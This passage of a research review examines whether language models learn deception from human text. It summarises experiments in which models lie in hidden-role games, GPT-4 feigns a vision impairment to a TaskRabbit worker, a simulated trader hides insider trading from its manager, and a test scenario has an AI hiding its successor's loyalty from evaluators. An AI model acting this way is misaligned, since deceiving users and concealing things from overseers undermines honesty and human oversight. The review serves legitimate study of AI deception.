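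The experiment is better evidence about what Gemma associates with lying than about how it would lie. The researchers asked for markers, so obvious ones were to be expected. Gemma had also never used any of the products, many of which were imaginary, so its "truthful" reviews were invented too, and differed from the deceptive ones only in how honest they were meant to sound.

### Making truths sound false

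In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) gave people and models a harder task: rewriting a statement to change an automated lie detector's verdict while keeping the statement's meaning and approximate length. The detector was trained on the collection of real and invented memories also used with FLAN-T5, and it was right 78% of the time. The researchers chose only statements it had classified correctly and confidently. After each attempt, the writer saw the detector's new verdict and confidence level, and could try again up to ten times.

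Other participants rated how well the rewrites kept the original meaning. The researchers dropped the 70 human rewrites rated least faithful, people who failed attention checks, and model rewrites that were too short. This left 501 rewriting sequences, 223 by people and 278 by Llama 3.3, which had done better than two other open-weight models.

| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that passed as truths | 52.7% | 90.6% |
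| Truths that passed as lies | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Change in sensory detail score, lies to truths | +0.81 | +2.26 |
| Change in sensory detail score, truths to lies | −2.96 | +2.57 |
| Change in words about thinking, lies to truths | −0.91 | −1.36 |
| Change in words about thinking, truths to lies | +1.93 | −2.32 |

The sensory detail score, taken from reality monitoring, is the rate of words about perception minus the rate of words about thinking. People raised it when they wanted a lie to sound true and lowered it when they wanted a truth to sound false. Llama raised it in both cases, and also made the text more complex by seven to nine school grades on a readability scale. It made nearly the same changes whatever the goal, and those changes happened to make the detector more likely to classify the text as truthful.

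To check whether Llama was simply rewriting statements and ignoring the goal, Pfründer and colleagues asked it, without mentioning deception, to paraphrase the same statements, and compared the results with its first attempts in the main experiment. Plain paraphrasing made 35.4% of the lies pass as truths, compared with 53.8% when Llama was given that goal. The goal therefore made some difference, but paraphrasing alone achieved about two thirds of that success rate. Plain paraphrasing made 0.8% of the truths pass as lies, compared with 0% when Llama was given that goal.

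The 90.6% in the table is partly due to retries, because Llama could make up to ten attempts, stopping when it succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 53.8% chance of success, three attempts would reach 90%. Plain paraphrasing was tried only once, so it is unclear how close it would have come with ten attempts.

Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people have a working, if unspoken, understanding of how lies sound. People can have this understanding and still be poor judges of lies, since a judge has to find weak cues among many other differences between writers, while someone rewriting a statement can add cues freely. The experiment's weakness is that it used only one detector. Its feedback may have helped people find features that this particular detector relied on, though this is less likely because they moved the cues in the directions reality monitoring predicts. The detector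 also covered a narrow kind of lie, since its false memories weren't attempts to mislead anyone.

### Fake reviews by people and by machines

Several researchers have instead compared human lies directly with text from models. In *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text* (2023), Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson compared 1,200 hotel reviews by people and by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's reviews were more analytic, emotional and descriptive, and harder to read. In *Master of Deceit* (2025), Trinh, Zarin and Rezapour used LIWC to compare reviews and interviews by people and by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The models' lies were wordier and more formal, with a more sophisticated vocabulary, while human liars referred more to other people and sounded more conversational.

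Neither result means that the models have a distinctive way of lying. If a feature averages L in lies and T in truths, the gap between a model's lies and a person's lies is

L_model − L_human = (T_model − T_human) + (D_model − D_human)

where D = L − T is the change that lying makes. The first bracket is the model's ordinary style, which has nothing to do with deception. Only the second bracket shows whether the model changes its writing in the way that people do when they lie. A wordy model will write wordy lies, even if lying doesn't affect its wordiness at all.

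In *I Slept Like a Baby*, Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues (2023) estimated 13 traits of the writer, such as age, extraversion and empathy, from the words in 400 genuine hotel reviews, 400 fake ones by people and 400 by ChatGPT. The genuine and fake human reviews differed reliably in only one trait, empathy. ChatGPT's reviews varied less and were easy to tell apart from both. On 11 of the 13 traits, they were closer to the fake human reviews than to the genuine ones. This similarity could come from the task, since ChatGPT and the fake reviewers had the same instructions and neither had stayed at the hotel, so it isn't clear evidence that ChatGPT had picked up the manner of people who fake reviews.

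Models have improved greatly since then, but their writing is still recognisable. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), current frontier models identified both who wrote the prose and who supplied the ideas in 91% of a sample of documents, up from 27% for GPT-4o. Machine style is a far stronger signal than any cue to lying, so a detector trained on human truths and machine-written "lies" would probably learn that style first.

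Giorgi and colleagues call ChatGPT's hotel reviews "inherently deceptive", in contrast to the intentional deception of a person paid to write a fake review. When ChatGPT writes that it slept like a baby, the sentence is false whatever anyone intended, because ChatGPT has never slept. The difference is real, but "deceptive" is a stretch, because someone who asks ChatGPT for a review knows that it hasn't stayed at the hotel. The deception begins when that person posts the review as a customer's. The published title of Markowitz and colleagues' paper in the *Journal of Language and Social Psychology* uses a better term, "inherently false", for this kind of AI communication.

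ChatGPT's reviews are false by definition, so there are no truthful ones to compare them with. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell what changes when the model tries to deceive. This limits how far the reviews can be used to study what models learn from human liars.

### Folklore without the habits

Papantoniou and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn common beliefs about lying, such as that liars are vague and avoid "I", without learning the faint habits of actual liars. The thin-signal view predicts this, since textbooks and advice columns state those beliefs outright, while real lies are rarely labelled. If models instead inherited their wording from real lies, their own lies would show real liars' cues at roughly their real strength.

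Llama's failure is harder to explain this way. Reality monitoring is standard folklore, and a writer who knew it could make a memory sound invented by cutting sensory detail and adding words about thinking. People did this, but Llama did the opposite. Llama may have differed from Gemma because of the instructions. The researchers told Gemma to use linguistic markers of deception, while Llama had only a goal and the detector's feedback. A model might know the folklore but not use it unless prompted to. The two experiments also used different models and measured different things, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. A simple test would be to repeat the experiment after giving Llama a list of the textbook cues.

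The judging results suggest that models may have learned something from real lies. Without fine-tuning, they judged descriptions of friends correctly about 55–58% of the time, which is slightly better than chance and similar to people. The newest models tested as judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, are weaker than the best models of late 2026. Sonnet was the most accurate of the four models in Markowitz and Levine's theory experiment, so a stronger model might do better.

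### What post-training might explain

Pfründer and colleagues propose another reason for Llama's failure. Post-training rewards assistants for being helpful and honest, and in practice honesty often means factual accuracy. An assistant might therefore treat deception as stating false facts and default to an honest-sounding style. If so, pretraining could have taught the model how liars write, and post-training could have kept that knowledge from showing in its output.

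Researchers also disagree about where truth bias comes from. Markowitz and Hancock suspect pretraining on human language. Velutharambath and colleagues found that the larger models they tested called most of the DEFABEL arguments truthful whatever the prompt. The researchers suspect that instruction-tuned models judge whether a claim is plausible rather than whether its writer believes it. Barkett and colleagues see a possible link with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, which can arise when training rewards the answers people prefer.

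DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model. R1 classified 92.5% of the hotel reviews as truthful and V3 only 60%, so later training can greatly change truth bias even when pretraining is the same. Pretraining may still be the original source of the bias, but it can't explain the difference between the two models.

The evidence on writing is more mixed. Plain paraphrasing made a third of the lies pass as truths, as expected if Llama's ordinary style sounds honest. But that style need not come from post-training. The detector may classify polished, complex prose as real memory, and Llama could have learned to write that way in pretraining, since developers already favour polished prose when they filter pretraining text. Gemma is also a post-trained assistant, and it produced many deceptive markers when asked. Post-training evidently doesn't erase what a model has learned about how lies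 sound, though it may keep the model from using it by default.

The writing experiments all used post-trained models, so they can't show what pretraining alone had taught. With a base model, a researcher wouldn't have to ask for a verdict at all. She could present each text once as part of a collection of fake reviews and once as part of a collection of genuine ones, and compute

score = log p(text | fake collection) − log p(text | genuine collection)

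If fake reviews scored higher on average than genuine ones by writers from the same source, the model would have learned something about how fake reviews read. She could express the difference as a d′ and compare it with the d′ for the assistant built on the same model. She could also have both models write reviews for each collection and check whether the cues in the fakes are as faint as in human lies or as exaggerated as in Gemma's.

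If the deception cues in the base model's fakes were about as strong as in human-written ones, and those in the assistant's fakes weren't, that would favour Pfründer and colleagues' explanation. If the base model also exaggerated the textbook cues, the folklore about lying would have come from pretraining. Olmo 3 would suit this test if the researcher used a version from before midtraining, because midtraining adds assistant-like text.

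## Whether learned deception carries over to new situations

A model could have learned strategies from human liars, such as the paid reviewer's complaint about the breakfast, even if its lies sound nothing like theirs. But the inheritance view matters outside fake reviews only if the model also uses a strategy in situations where it has never seen anyone use it.

### What would count as transfer

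A deceptive strategy transfers if a model learns it from its training text and then uses it to mislead in a situation unlike that text.

Suppose a coding assistant builds a payment system that sometimes charges customers twice, then tells its user that one button is slightly out of line and everything else works. This has the same structure as the reviewer's trick of admitting a small fault to make it easier to believe there is no large one, but in a software report, which is very different from a hotel review. However, the assistant might have noticed the button and missed the double charges. A researcher could test this by changing what the user knows. If the user has already seen the double charges, the remark about the button can't hide them, and an assistant that was using it as a trick should stop claiming that everything else works.

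A model that repeats the breakfast trick in another hotel review may only be reproducing reviews from its training data, while false statements in a new kind of task may only be mistakes. Most experiments on deceptive models leave one of these explanations open.

### A burglar, a CAPTCHA and a stock trader

The early experiments mainly showed that models could deceive. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out, deceiving someone on purpose requires treating that person's false belief as a step in a plan. Thilo Hagendorff tested this ability in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). Models read short scenarios and chose between two actions, one of which would mislead another character, for example by sending a burglar to the wrong room. The prompt gave the model a goal that only the misleading action would achieve. GPT-4 chose the deceptive action in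 98.33% of the false-recommendation tasks and all of the false-label tasks. ChatGPT did so in 89.58% and 97.92%, respectively. GPT-2 XL, a much older model, did so in 49.58% across both types, no better than chance.

The journal version of Hagendorff's paper (2024) describes deception strategies as "nonexistent" in earlier models, which seems too strong. GPT-3's text-davinci-003 chose the deceptive action 62.71% of the time. Hagendorff counts this as chance, but his statistics imply 240 answers per task, or 480 across two tasks. If those answers were independent, coin flips would almost never produce a result that high. The ability probably developed gradually. No model reliably handled the second-order tasks, which add a further layer of reasoning about what one character thinks another believes.

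The 2023 survey *AI Deception* recounts a test by the Alignment Research Center in which GPT-4 also deceived a real person. The model's task was to hire someone through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep robots out. When the worker questioned its identity, GPT-4 pretended to have a vision impairment, a plausible reason to need help with such a puzzle. Nobody had suggested lying. However, a single anecdote doesn't show how often a model would do this.

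In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues built a longer scenario, a simulated stock-trading firm, which Shkolnikov later analysed and reconstructed for his own experiments. GPT-4 plays an investment manager under pressure to perform. It receives a tip about a merger that isn't public, and after trading it has to report to its own manager. The prompt never tells it to lie, yet GPT-4 traded on the tip and left it out of its report. How often it made the trade depended heavily on the instructions, which ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging such trades. The pressure and the opportunity stayed the same throughout, so the role described in the prompt clearly mattered.

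### Lying to win

DeLeeuw and colleagues tested far more models with a hidden-role game they designed. They wrote five rounds of fake history, including speeches by the model's own character, and asked the model to continue in the sixth. Players demand to know its party, and one warns that silence will count as an admission. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 lied every time, and models in the middle tier lied in 90–100% of trials. The smallest models were often too confused about their role to play the game.

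Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with 2 lies in 10 trials. But according to a note elsewhere in the paper, only two of the ten Grok trials remained after the researchers lost access to an account, so the 20% rate may reflect missing records rather than honesty.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also changed the names of the parties. All six models that played a version about snails and slugs lied at least once. In a version with "Truthers" and "Liars", Claude 3.7 Sonnet openly said it was a Liar, while Qwen2.5-72B, which led the Truthers, claimed to be a Liar and promised to lead with integrity. The lying evidently doesn't depend on political words. But renaming Fascists as slugs is a small change when the rules and the course of the game stay the same.

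The game is also a poor example of a new situation. DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted it from Secret Hitler, a published board game, and people have posted huge numbers of similar games online, including the Mafia games that de Ruiter and Kachergis collected. A model could easily have read that a hidden leader should claim to be on the other side. Two older results in *Understanding Large Language Models* have the same problem. GPT-4 killed without being caught more often than smaller models in a game called Hoodwinked, and a system that combined GPT-4 with a reward-based policy for choosing actions won as often as people did when playing the werewolf in Werewolf. That system's skill may have come partly from the rewards rather than from text.

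The 2025 experiments on unsolicited deception used simpler games, similar to the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates. The model could send the other player a message in its own words before moving, and the researchers varied how useful a misleading message would be. Every model they tested misrepresented its move in at least some conditions, and models generally did so more often when it would benefit them. Models that were better at reasoning tended to deceive more. Because the benefit of lying varied, these results are better evidence that gain drives the deception than results from a game in which lying always helps. They are weak evidence of transfer, however, because the prisoner's dilemma must be among the most written-about games in any corpus.

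### Contradictions on ordinary puzzles

Wu and colleagues removed the game and the goal, and gave 16 models puzzles about who can contact whom. The prompt lists facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres" in random order, and the model has to say whether the first person in a chain can reach the last. The chain is complete in half of the basic puzzles and missing one link in the other half. The names are random pairings, so the model can't have memorised the answers. Each model received 1,000 puzzles of each type at each of seven lengths, from 3 to 80 names.

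After a puzzle with a missing link, the model answers a second question about a shorter stretch of the same chain, with the same link missing. Wu and colleagues treat the answer to this easier question as a sign of what the model believes. They then compute two scores:

intention = log [P(correct | chain complete) / P(correct | link missing)]

behaviour = P(long question wrong and short question right)

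A positive intention score means the model tends to report connections that don't exist, which Wu and colleagues call fabrication. A negative score means it tends to miss real ones, which they call concealment. To cancel out any preference for the word "yes", they also ask each question in reverse ("cannot contact") and combine the results with a geometric mean.

With ten names, the behaviour score was 0.617 for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.470 for GPT-4o mini, 0.280 for GPT-4o and 0.269 for GPT-4.1. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini both scored 0.000. The zero for o3-mini is misleading because the score is a geometric mean, which is zero if either number is zero, and the model contradicted itself on 10.4% of the reversed questions but never on the direct ones. Longer chains generally raised both scores, and across models the two scores rose together. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that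 models deceive without being prompted to.

But a model that sometimes fails to check the whole chain would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model always gets short chains right, but 60% of the time it checks only part of a long chain and assumes the rest connects. It would get every complete long chain right and only 40% of the broken ones. Its intention score would be log(1/0.4), or about 0.92, and its behaviour score would be 0.6. Both scores are high even though the model has not tried to mislead anyone.

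The reasoning that two Qwen models wrote before answering looks a lot like skimming. In one example, Qwen3-235B included an invented link in a list of real ones and concluded that the chain was complete. On the shorter question, it reasoned at length and answered correctly. Wu and colleagues found no stated intention to deceive. For broken chains of 80 names, the model wrote an average of about 15,000 characters of reasoning before initial answers that it later contradicted, compared with about 36,000 for all initial answers.

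In one example that is harder to dismiss, Qwen3-30B wrote that it had checked "all possible paths" when it hadn't even mentioned all the names. A false claim of thoroughness could persuade a user to trust a wrong answer. But people usually write such a claim at the end of a search, so the model may have produced it as a stock phrase.

A further experiment gave models a reason to mislead by inviting them to agree with a user who claimed a strong intuition that a path existed. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 then leaned further towards finding a path, but they contradicted themselves only slightly more often, if at all. The contradictions seem to depend mainly on how hard the puzzle is.

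The effect of model size also makes the puzzle results look more like mistakes than strategy. A strategy takes ability, so it should become more common as models improve, while mistakes should become rarer. In DeLeeuw and colleagues' game, the more capable models seemed to lie more, and in Hagendorff's tasks, the newer models were much better at deceiving. In the puzzles, however, larger open models tended to have lower scores, although the relationship was weak.

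### Four claims behind one lie

Shkolnikov argues that researchers often treat four different claims as one: that a model produced a misleading output, that it preferred that output to the truth, that it did so because of what misleading the reader would achieve, and that the strategy originated in the model rather than in its prompt or training data. Each claim needs its own evidence. He tested them on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

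A model can give a false answer even when it ranks the true one higher, because sampling draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Shkolnikov had the models answer counting questions about an equipment log. In most cases, the sampling procedure excluded the false answer. In the rest, about one sampled answer in five was false, including some where the model ranked the true answer higher.

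Another experiment with the stock trader tested whether a preference for a false answer depends on misleading someone. The model has traded on a tip, and a manager called Amy asks whether it received non-public information. In one version Amy knows nothing about where the trade came from, and in the other she has already seen the tip. With the money at stake held equal, Gemma's preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. These are averages, and the effects were much larger for positively worded questions (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than for negatively worded ones (8 and 1).

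This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that a model conceals something because the reader can be misled. However, the sentence saying that Amy knows also repeats the true answer to her question, that the model heard about the merger before it was public. Reading the truth a second time might make any model more likely to state it. A follow-up experiment with different wording did not establish that the effect worked through Amy's beliefs. Shkolnikov also varied whether hiding the tip would protect the profits, but he draws no conclusion from that part because the models failed checks on whether they had understood the payoffs.

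To investigate where the strategy came from, Shkolnikov compared a prompt that gave the model a motive for hiding the tip with one that also told it how, by crediting the trade to public analysis. Including the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. This increase is not very surprising, since models are trained extensively to follow instructions, and it doesn't show where any concealment came from when the prompt supplied only the motive. Shkolnikov accepts that pretraining remains a possible source even when the prompt supplies only a role.

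The hidden-role game supports some of the four claims more strongly than others. The output is plainly false, because the prompt tells the model its party and the model names the other one. Ten lies in ten trials is also fair evidence that a model prefers the lie, since a model that gave the lie a probability below one half would produce that result less than once in a thousand times. But some models had only two trials, and two lies in two trials is weaker evidence because such a model could produce it almost a quarter of the time.

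The evidence that the models lied to win is weaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the system couldn't verify its answer and that claiming to be a Liberal would give it the best chance. This suggests a motive, but the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. DeLeeuw and colleagues changed the names of the parties but kept an incentive to lie. A stronger test would include a version without that incentive, in which the voters want to elect the hidden leader or already know who it is. If the models still lied in that version, trying to win wouldn't explain it.

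The order to win ruthlessly and the hints that lying will go unpunished supply nearly all of the model's strategy.

### Which strategies appear

The models in these experiments used or considered several recognisable ways of misleading others. GPT-4's claim to have a vision impairment and the false party claims were fabrications. The simulated trader relied on omission. Gemini considered deflecting suspicion by asking how anyone could prove what it thought and telling the others to focus on choosing a unifying leader. It decided on a direct lie instead, and planned to support it by citing its past nominations and the law against lying in speeches. Citing the law comes close to a misleading truth, since the law exists in the game but gives no reason to believe the speaker.

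How often each strategy appears depends as much on the experiment as on the model. Omission is of little use once a player has announced that silence means guilt. Hagendorff's tasks offer only two actions, and Wu and colleagues' puzzles allow only the answers "yes" and "no", whereas a trader writing a report has far more room to leave things out. To find out which strategies a model favours, researchers would need a setting in which several strategies work equally well.

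People use all of these strategies, so models could plausibly have learned them from human text, but none of these experiments traces a strategy to its source. DeLeeuw and colleagues' remarks about the Enron emails are a conjecture. Wu and colleagues suspect that the puzzle results come from pretraining, but they did not test this. *Understanding Large Language Models* leaves open whether the jump between GPT-3 and GPT-4 on Hagendorff's tasks came from size, memorising more data or newer training methods.

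### Whether the origin matters

One could reply that a customer who loses a refund because a chatbot misled her is harmed equally whether the chatbot copied the trick, worked it out or stumbled on it. *AI Deception* defines deception by its effects partly for this reason, and Shkolnikov agrees that deceptive behaviour can do harm without deceptive intention. The rate of misleading answers and the damage they do are what count for a company deciding whether to let a model handle refunds.

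The origin of a deception matters more when the company tries to fix it. If the trick came from the prompt, rewriting the prompt may be enough. If it came from pretraining, changing the training text might help, but that might achieve little if the model learned the trick from a reward. The origin also affects how predictable the next deception is. A model that only recalls tricks is most dangerous where people have already used them, so a list of known frauds would be a good guide for testing it, but a model that invents tricks could deceive in ways that aren't on any list.

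### Recall, recombination and invention

A test of where a strategy came from would need two models that differ in what they have read. A researcher could train both on the same corpus, except that one also reads many stories in which reviewers admit a small fault to hide a large one. The other would read equally long stories about reviewers who don't use the trick. Both would then go through the same post-training. She would test them on hotel reviews, on job references and on software reports, sometimes with a reader who can be misled and sometimes with one who already knows the truth. The effect of having read about the trick would be

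T = (E₁ − E₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

E is how often the exposed model uses the trick, and U is how often the unexposed model does. The subscript 1 marks readers who can be misled, and 0 marks readers who already know. Suppose the exposed model used the trick in 40% of software reports to readers who could be misled and 10% of reports to readers who knew, while the unexposed model used it in 15% and 10%. Then T would be (40 − 10) − (15 − 10), or 25 percentage points.

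If T were large for reviews and close to zero for software reports, the model would mostly be recalling what it had read. If T stayed large for software reports, and a search of the corpus found no software reports that used the trick, the model would be recombining a strategy from one setting with facts about another, which would meet the criterion for transfer. A large difference between U₁ and U₀ in the unexposed model would indicate invention, meaning that a model can work out the trick from the situation without having read about anyone using it.

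It is hard to find a model that has had no exposure to the trick being tested. Admitting a small fault to hide a large one, for example, is so common that no filter could remove every instance, and a search for particular words would miss most of them. A researcher would do better to invent a trick that depends on the rules of an imaginary world. Traders in that world might mark damaged goods with a blue thread, and a dishonest trader might also put the thread on sound goods so that buyers stop paying attention to it. The researcher could then control every story about the blue thread. But discrediting warnings with false alarms is an old trick, so a model that came up with the thread version unaided might still be recombining something it had read.

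## Whether changing the training text changes how often models deceive

The blue-thread stories would test one invented trick. To find out whether ordinary human lies make models more deceptive, researchers would have to train models that differ only in how many of those lies their training text contains.

We can't make this comparison with existing models, because every large model was trained on fake reviews, novels about swindlers and reports of fraud. Models trained on different corpora usually differ in other ways too. If a model trained on text filtered with the FineWeb-Edu classifier lied less than one trained on unfiltered text, the cause might be far fewer reviews in its training text, but it might equally be less spam or more textbooks.

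### Adding and removing text about AI

In the closest experiment so far, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the training text about AI to test whether models come to behave like the AI systems it describes. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and compared four mixes. The first was unfiltered. The second left out documents about AI, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining text, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The last two kept the unfiltered text and added about 1% of synthetic documents, written by other models. These documents showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations in one mix and behaving well in the other.

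The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one acceptable action and one "misaligned" action, which would serve the AI at the expense of what its developers or users want. In one question, the AI is designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts on AI safety. The synthetic documents portray scenarios like the ones in those questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. Claude wrote the other 1,503 questions from a textbook, and Tice and colleagues generated no documents for them.

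The table gives the share of misaligned choices. It includes two more models that were trained on the synthetic documents only in a short extra stage at the end of base training. The "after" columns show results after post-training, with the models prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Articles, base | Textbook, base | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
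| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is partly like the effect of coaching for an exam, because the training documents cover the scenarios in the test. The textbook questions are a fairer test, and the fall there was about as large, from 40% to 6%. But the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and they cover similar dangers. The results therefore show that the effect extends to new questions, but not whether it extends to new kinds of situations.

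A model that guessed would choose the misaligned answer 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% is closer to indifference than to a preference for misaligned answers. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer because of its position. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, so choosing by position pulls a model's score towards 50%. For most prompts, the base models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. If position decided a fifth of the answers from a model with a true rate of 31%, its score would rise only to about 35%. Position therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the difference between the unfiltered and filtered models.

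The 74% figure is better evidence that reading about misbehaving AI can make a model choose to misbehave, because guessing can't produce it. The model with that result also shared its pretraining with the unfiltered model, so the two differ mainly in the final stage. The other mixes required separate training runs, and the unfiltered model's pretraining came from an earlier project, *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

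Each mix had only one run, so abrupt changes during pretraining could affect the comparison. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of Olmo 3 on sums whose example answers ran 1, 2, 3. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. At the low point, it was continuing the sequence instead of adding. Such swings are unlikely to explain the fall from 45% to 9%, which appears on both sets of questions and at several training stages, but they could explain a difference of a few points.

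### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues post-trained every model the same way, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The model whose earlier training included text about well-behaved AI throughout still made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the unfiltered model. Removing text about AI had lowered the rate by 14 percentage points before post-training, but lowered it by only 6 afterward.

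The results for the models trained on text about misbehaving AI are harder to explain. The model trained on it throughout pretraining ended up better than the unfiltered model, at 21%, while the one trained on it only at the end stayed worse, at 43%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. They left out the reinforcement learning that large developers now use, and their safety examples mostly concerned dangerous requests from users, so a commercial developer's post-training might reduce the original difference further.

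The results support the role view, since changing how AI characters behave in the training text changed how a model answered as an AI. But they give less support for training on the stories that Marks and colleagues recommend. When Tice and colleagues added fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, it worked much less well than the documents written around the test scenarios. Too much of the stories' text may be plot and scenery, or their low-stakes examples may be too remote from the test.

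These results don't show what models learn from human lies. The filter matched terms such as "HAL 9000" and "OpenAI", or a word such as "robot" in the same document as a word such as "deceives". A paid hotel review or a judgment in a fraud case would normally pass through it. The score also combines deception with power-seeking, flattery and other misbehaviour, so it could fall without any change in deception. And a model that chooses the honest option in a list may still deceive a customer. Tice and colleagues accept that their test measures what a model is inclined to do in simple scenarios, not whether it would carry out a deception.

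### Falsehoods that people believed

There is a longer record of models learning falsehoods from text by mistaken people. When *TruthfulQA* appeared in 2021, the best model gave truthful answers to 58% of its 817 questions, compared with 94% for a person who could look things up. Larger models generally did worse. When researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless, while the largest model's answer was that you get seven years of bad luck.

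We would expect this if models learn falsehoods by imitation, because a larger model is better at predicting human text, including superstitions. The researchers chose the questions partly by dropping ones that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which made that model look worse. But the largest GPT-Neo/J model, which wasn't used to select questions, was also 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that didn't involve misconceptions.

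*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update from the benchmark's creators, reported that the pattern has reversed and larger models now tend to do better, apparently even before post-training. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which the update says suggests that post-training makes models more truthful. But *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that training on human preferences lowered accuracy on an earlier multiple-choice version by 25% on average, with most of the drop coming from the initial stage of training on example answers.

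The scores may be somewhat misleading. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier that never saw the questions picked the true answer in the new two-choice version 68.9% of the time. It used six features, such as length and the number of negations. Negations help because the correct answer to a question about a myth is often a denial. A model could raise its score by learning how the test's writers tend to word true answers.

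A model comes closer to lying when it repeats one of these falsehoods even though it represents the correct answer internally. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B on 125 questions that asserted a falsehood, and the model answered 29 of them wrongly. In 25 of those 29 cases, the researchers could read the true answer from the model's internal activity. Most of the errors came from questions that took the falsehood for granted, so the model may have been going along with the questioner. That habit would produce false answers even if everyone who wrote the training text had been honest.

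*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B gave correct completions a lower probability after a run of false sentences than after true ones. A model could learn this from a corpus in which false statements tend to appear together, whether their writers were lying or mistaken. Imitation remains the most likely explanation of the early results, but it hasn't been demonstrated, because nobody changed the training text in these studies of Llama and TruthfulQA.

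### Tracing an answer to its sources

Training-data attribution starts from something a model has written and estimates which documents made it more likely. Retraining the model without each document in turn would be hopelessly expensive. Influence functions, which Grosse and colleagues applied to large language models in 2023, estimate the result instead:

influence of d on y ≈ ∇log p(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(d)

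Here *y* is the model's answer, *d* is a training document, ∇ is how a log probability responds to small changes in each of the model's internal numbers, and *H* is how sharply the training penalty curves as those numbers change. If the result is positive, giving the document slightly more weight in training would have made the answer more likely. Tice and colleagues mention that Pan and colleagues and Jaburi and colleagues (both 2025) later also tried to connect bad behaviour to particular training examples.

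If a chatbot lied about a refund, attribution might rank a fraudulent email as highly influential, which would be a more specific lead than knowing that the Pile contains Enron's emails. But it might rank an ordinary refund policy just as highly because the wording is similar. Attribution also estimates only the effect of slightly changing one document's weight in training. If the model learned the same kind of deception from thousands of documents, each may have little influence, and the model would still deceive this way after the top few were removed. Attribution is therefore most useful for choosing which documents to remove, and a researcher would still have to retrain the model without them to see whether it lies less.

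### Bad text that makes correction easier

Removing lies from a corpus could also backfire. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, until they made up as much as a quarter of the corpus. They trained a one-billion-parameter Olmo model twice on each mix and scored the toxicity of its writing from 0 to 100.

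| Later correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful language | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering pushes a model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text. The model trained on 4chan data was initially more toxic than the one trained without it, but less toxic after every kind of correction. Li and colleagues also found that simple classifiers could identify toxic text more accurately from its activations, and they think a clearer internal concept of toxicity made the corrections more effective. The benefit from steering peaked when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data, then declined. Stronger steering reduced toxicity further but made the model noticeably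 worse at predicting ordinary text.

Li and colleagues list dishonest content among the material developers usually exclude from training data, but they tested only toxic content. Fake reviews probably wouldn't work the same way. An insult is usually recognisable from its words, but a fake review looks much like a real one, so reading more of them might not give a model a clearer concept of lying. Documents that expose a lie seem more promising, because they show the difference between what the liar said and what she believed.

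*Deep Ignorance* adds a reason to doubt that filtering would make models honest. Filtering out text related to biological threats durably kept that knowledge out of models, but filtering out toxic or harmful text didn't seem to prevent toxicity or stop models from trying to comply with harmful requests. Knowledge of a particular fraud may likewise be easier to filter out than a willingness to mislead.

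Filtering human lies out of training text would be difficult. The survey *AI Deception* describes filtering as often too expensive at scale. Detectors are also too weak to remove most lies without discarding much honest text. Judging documents one by one may also miss some harmful data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that fine-tuning on answers that were appropriate in their original context could still make a model misbehave.

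### How later training changes deception

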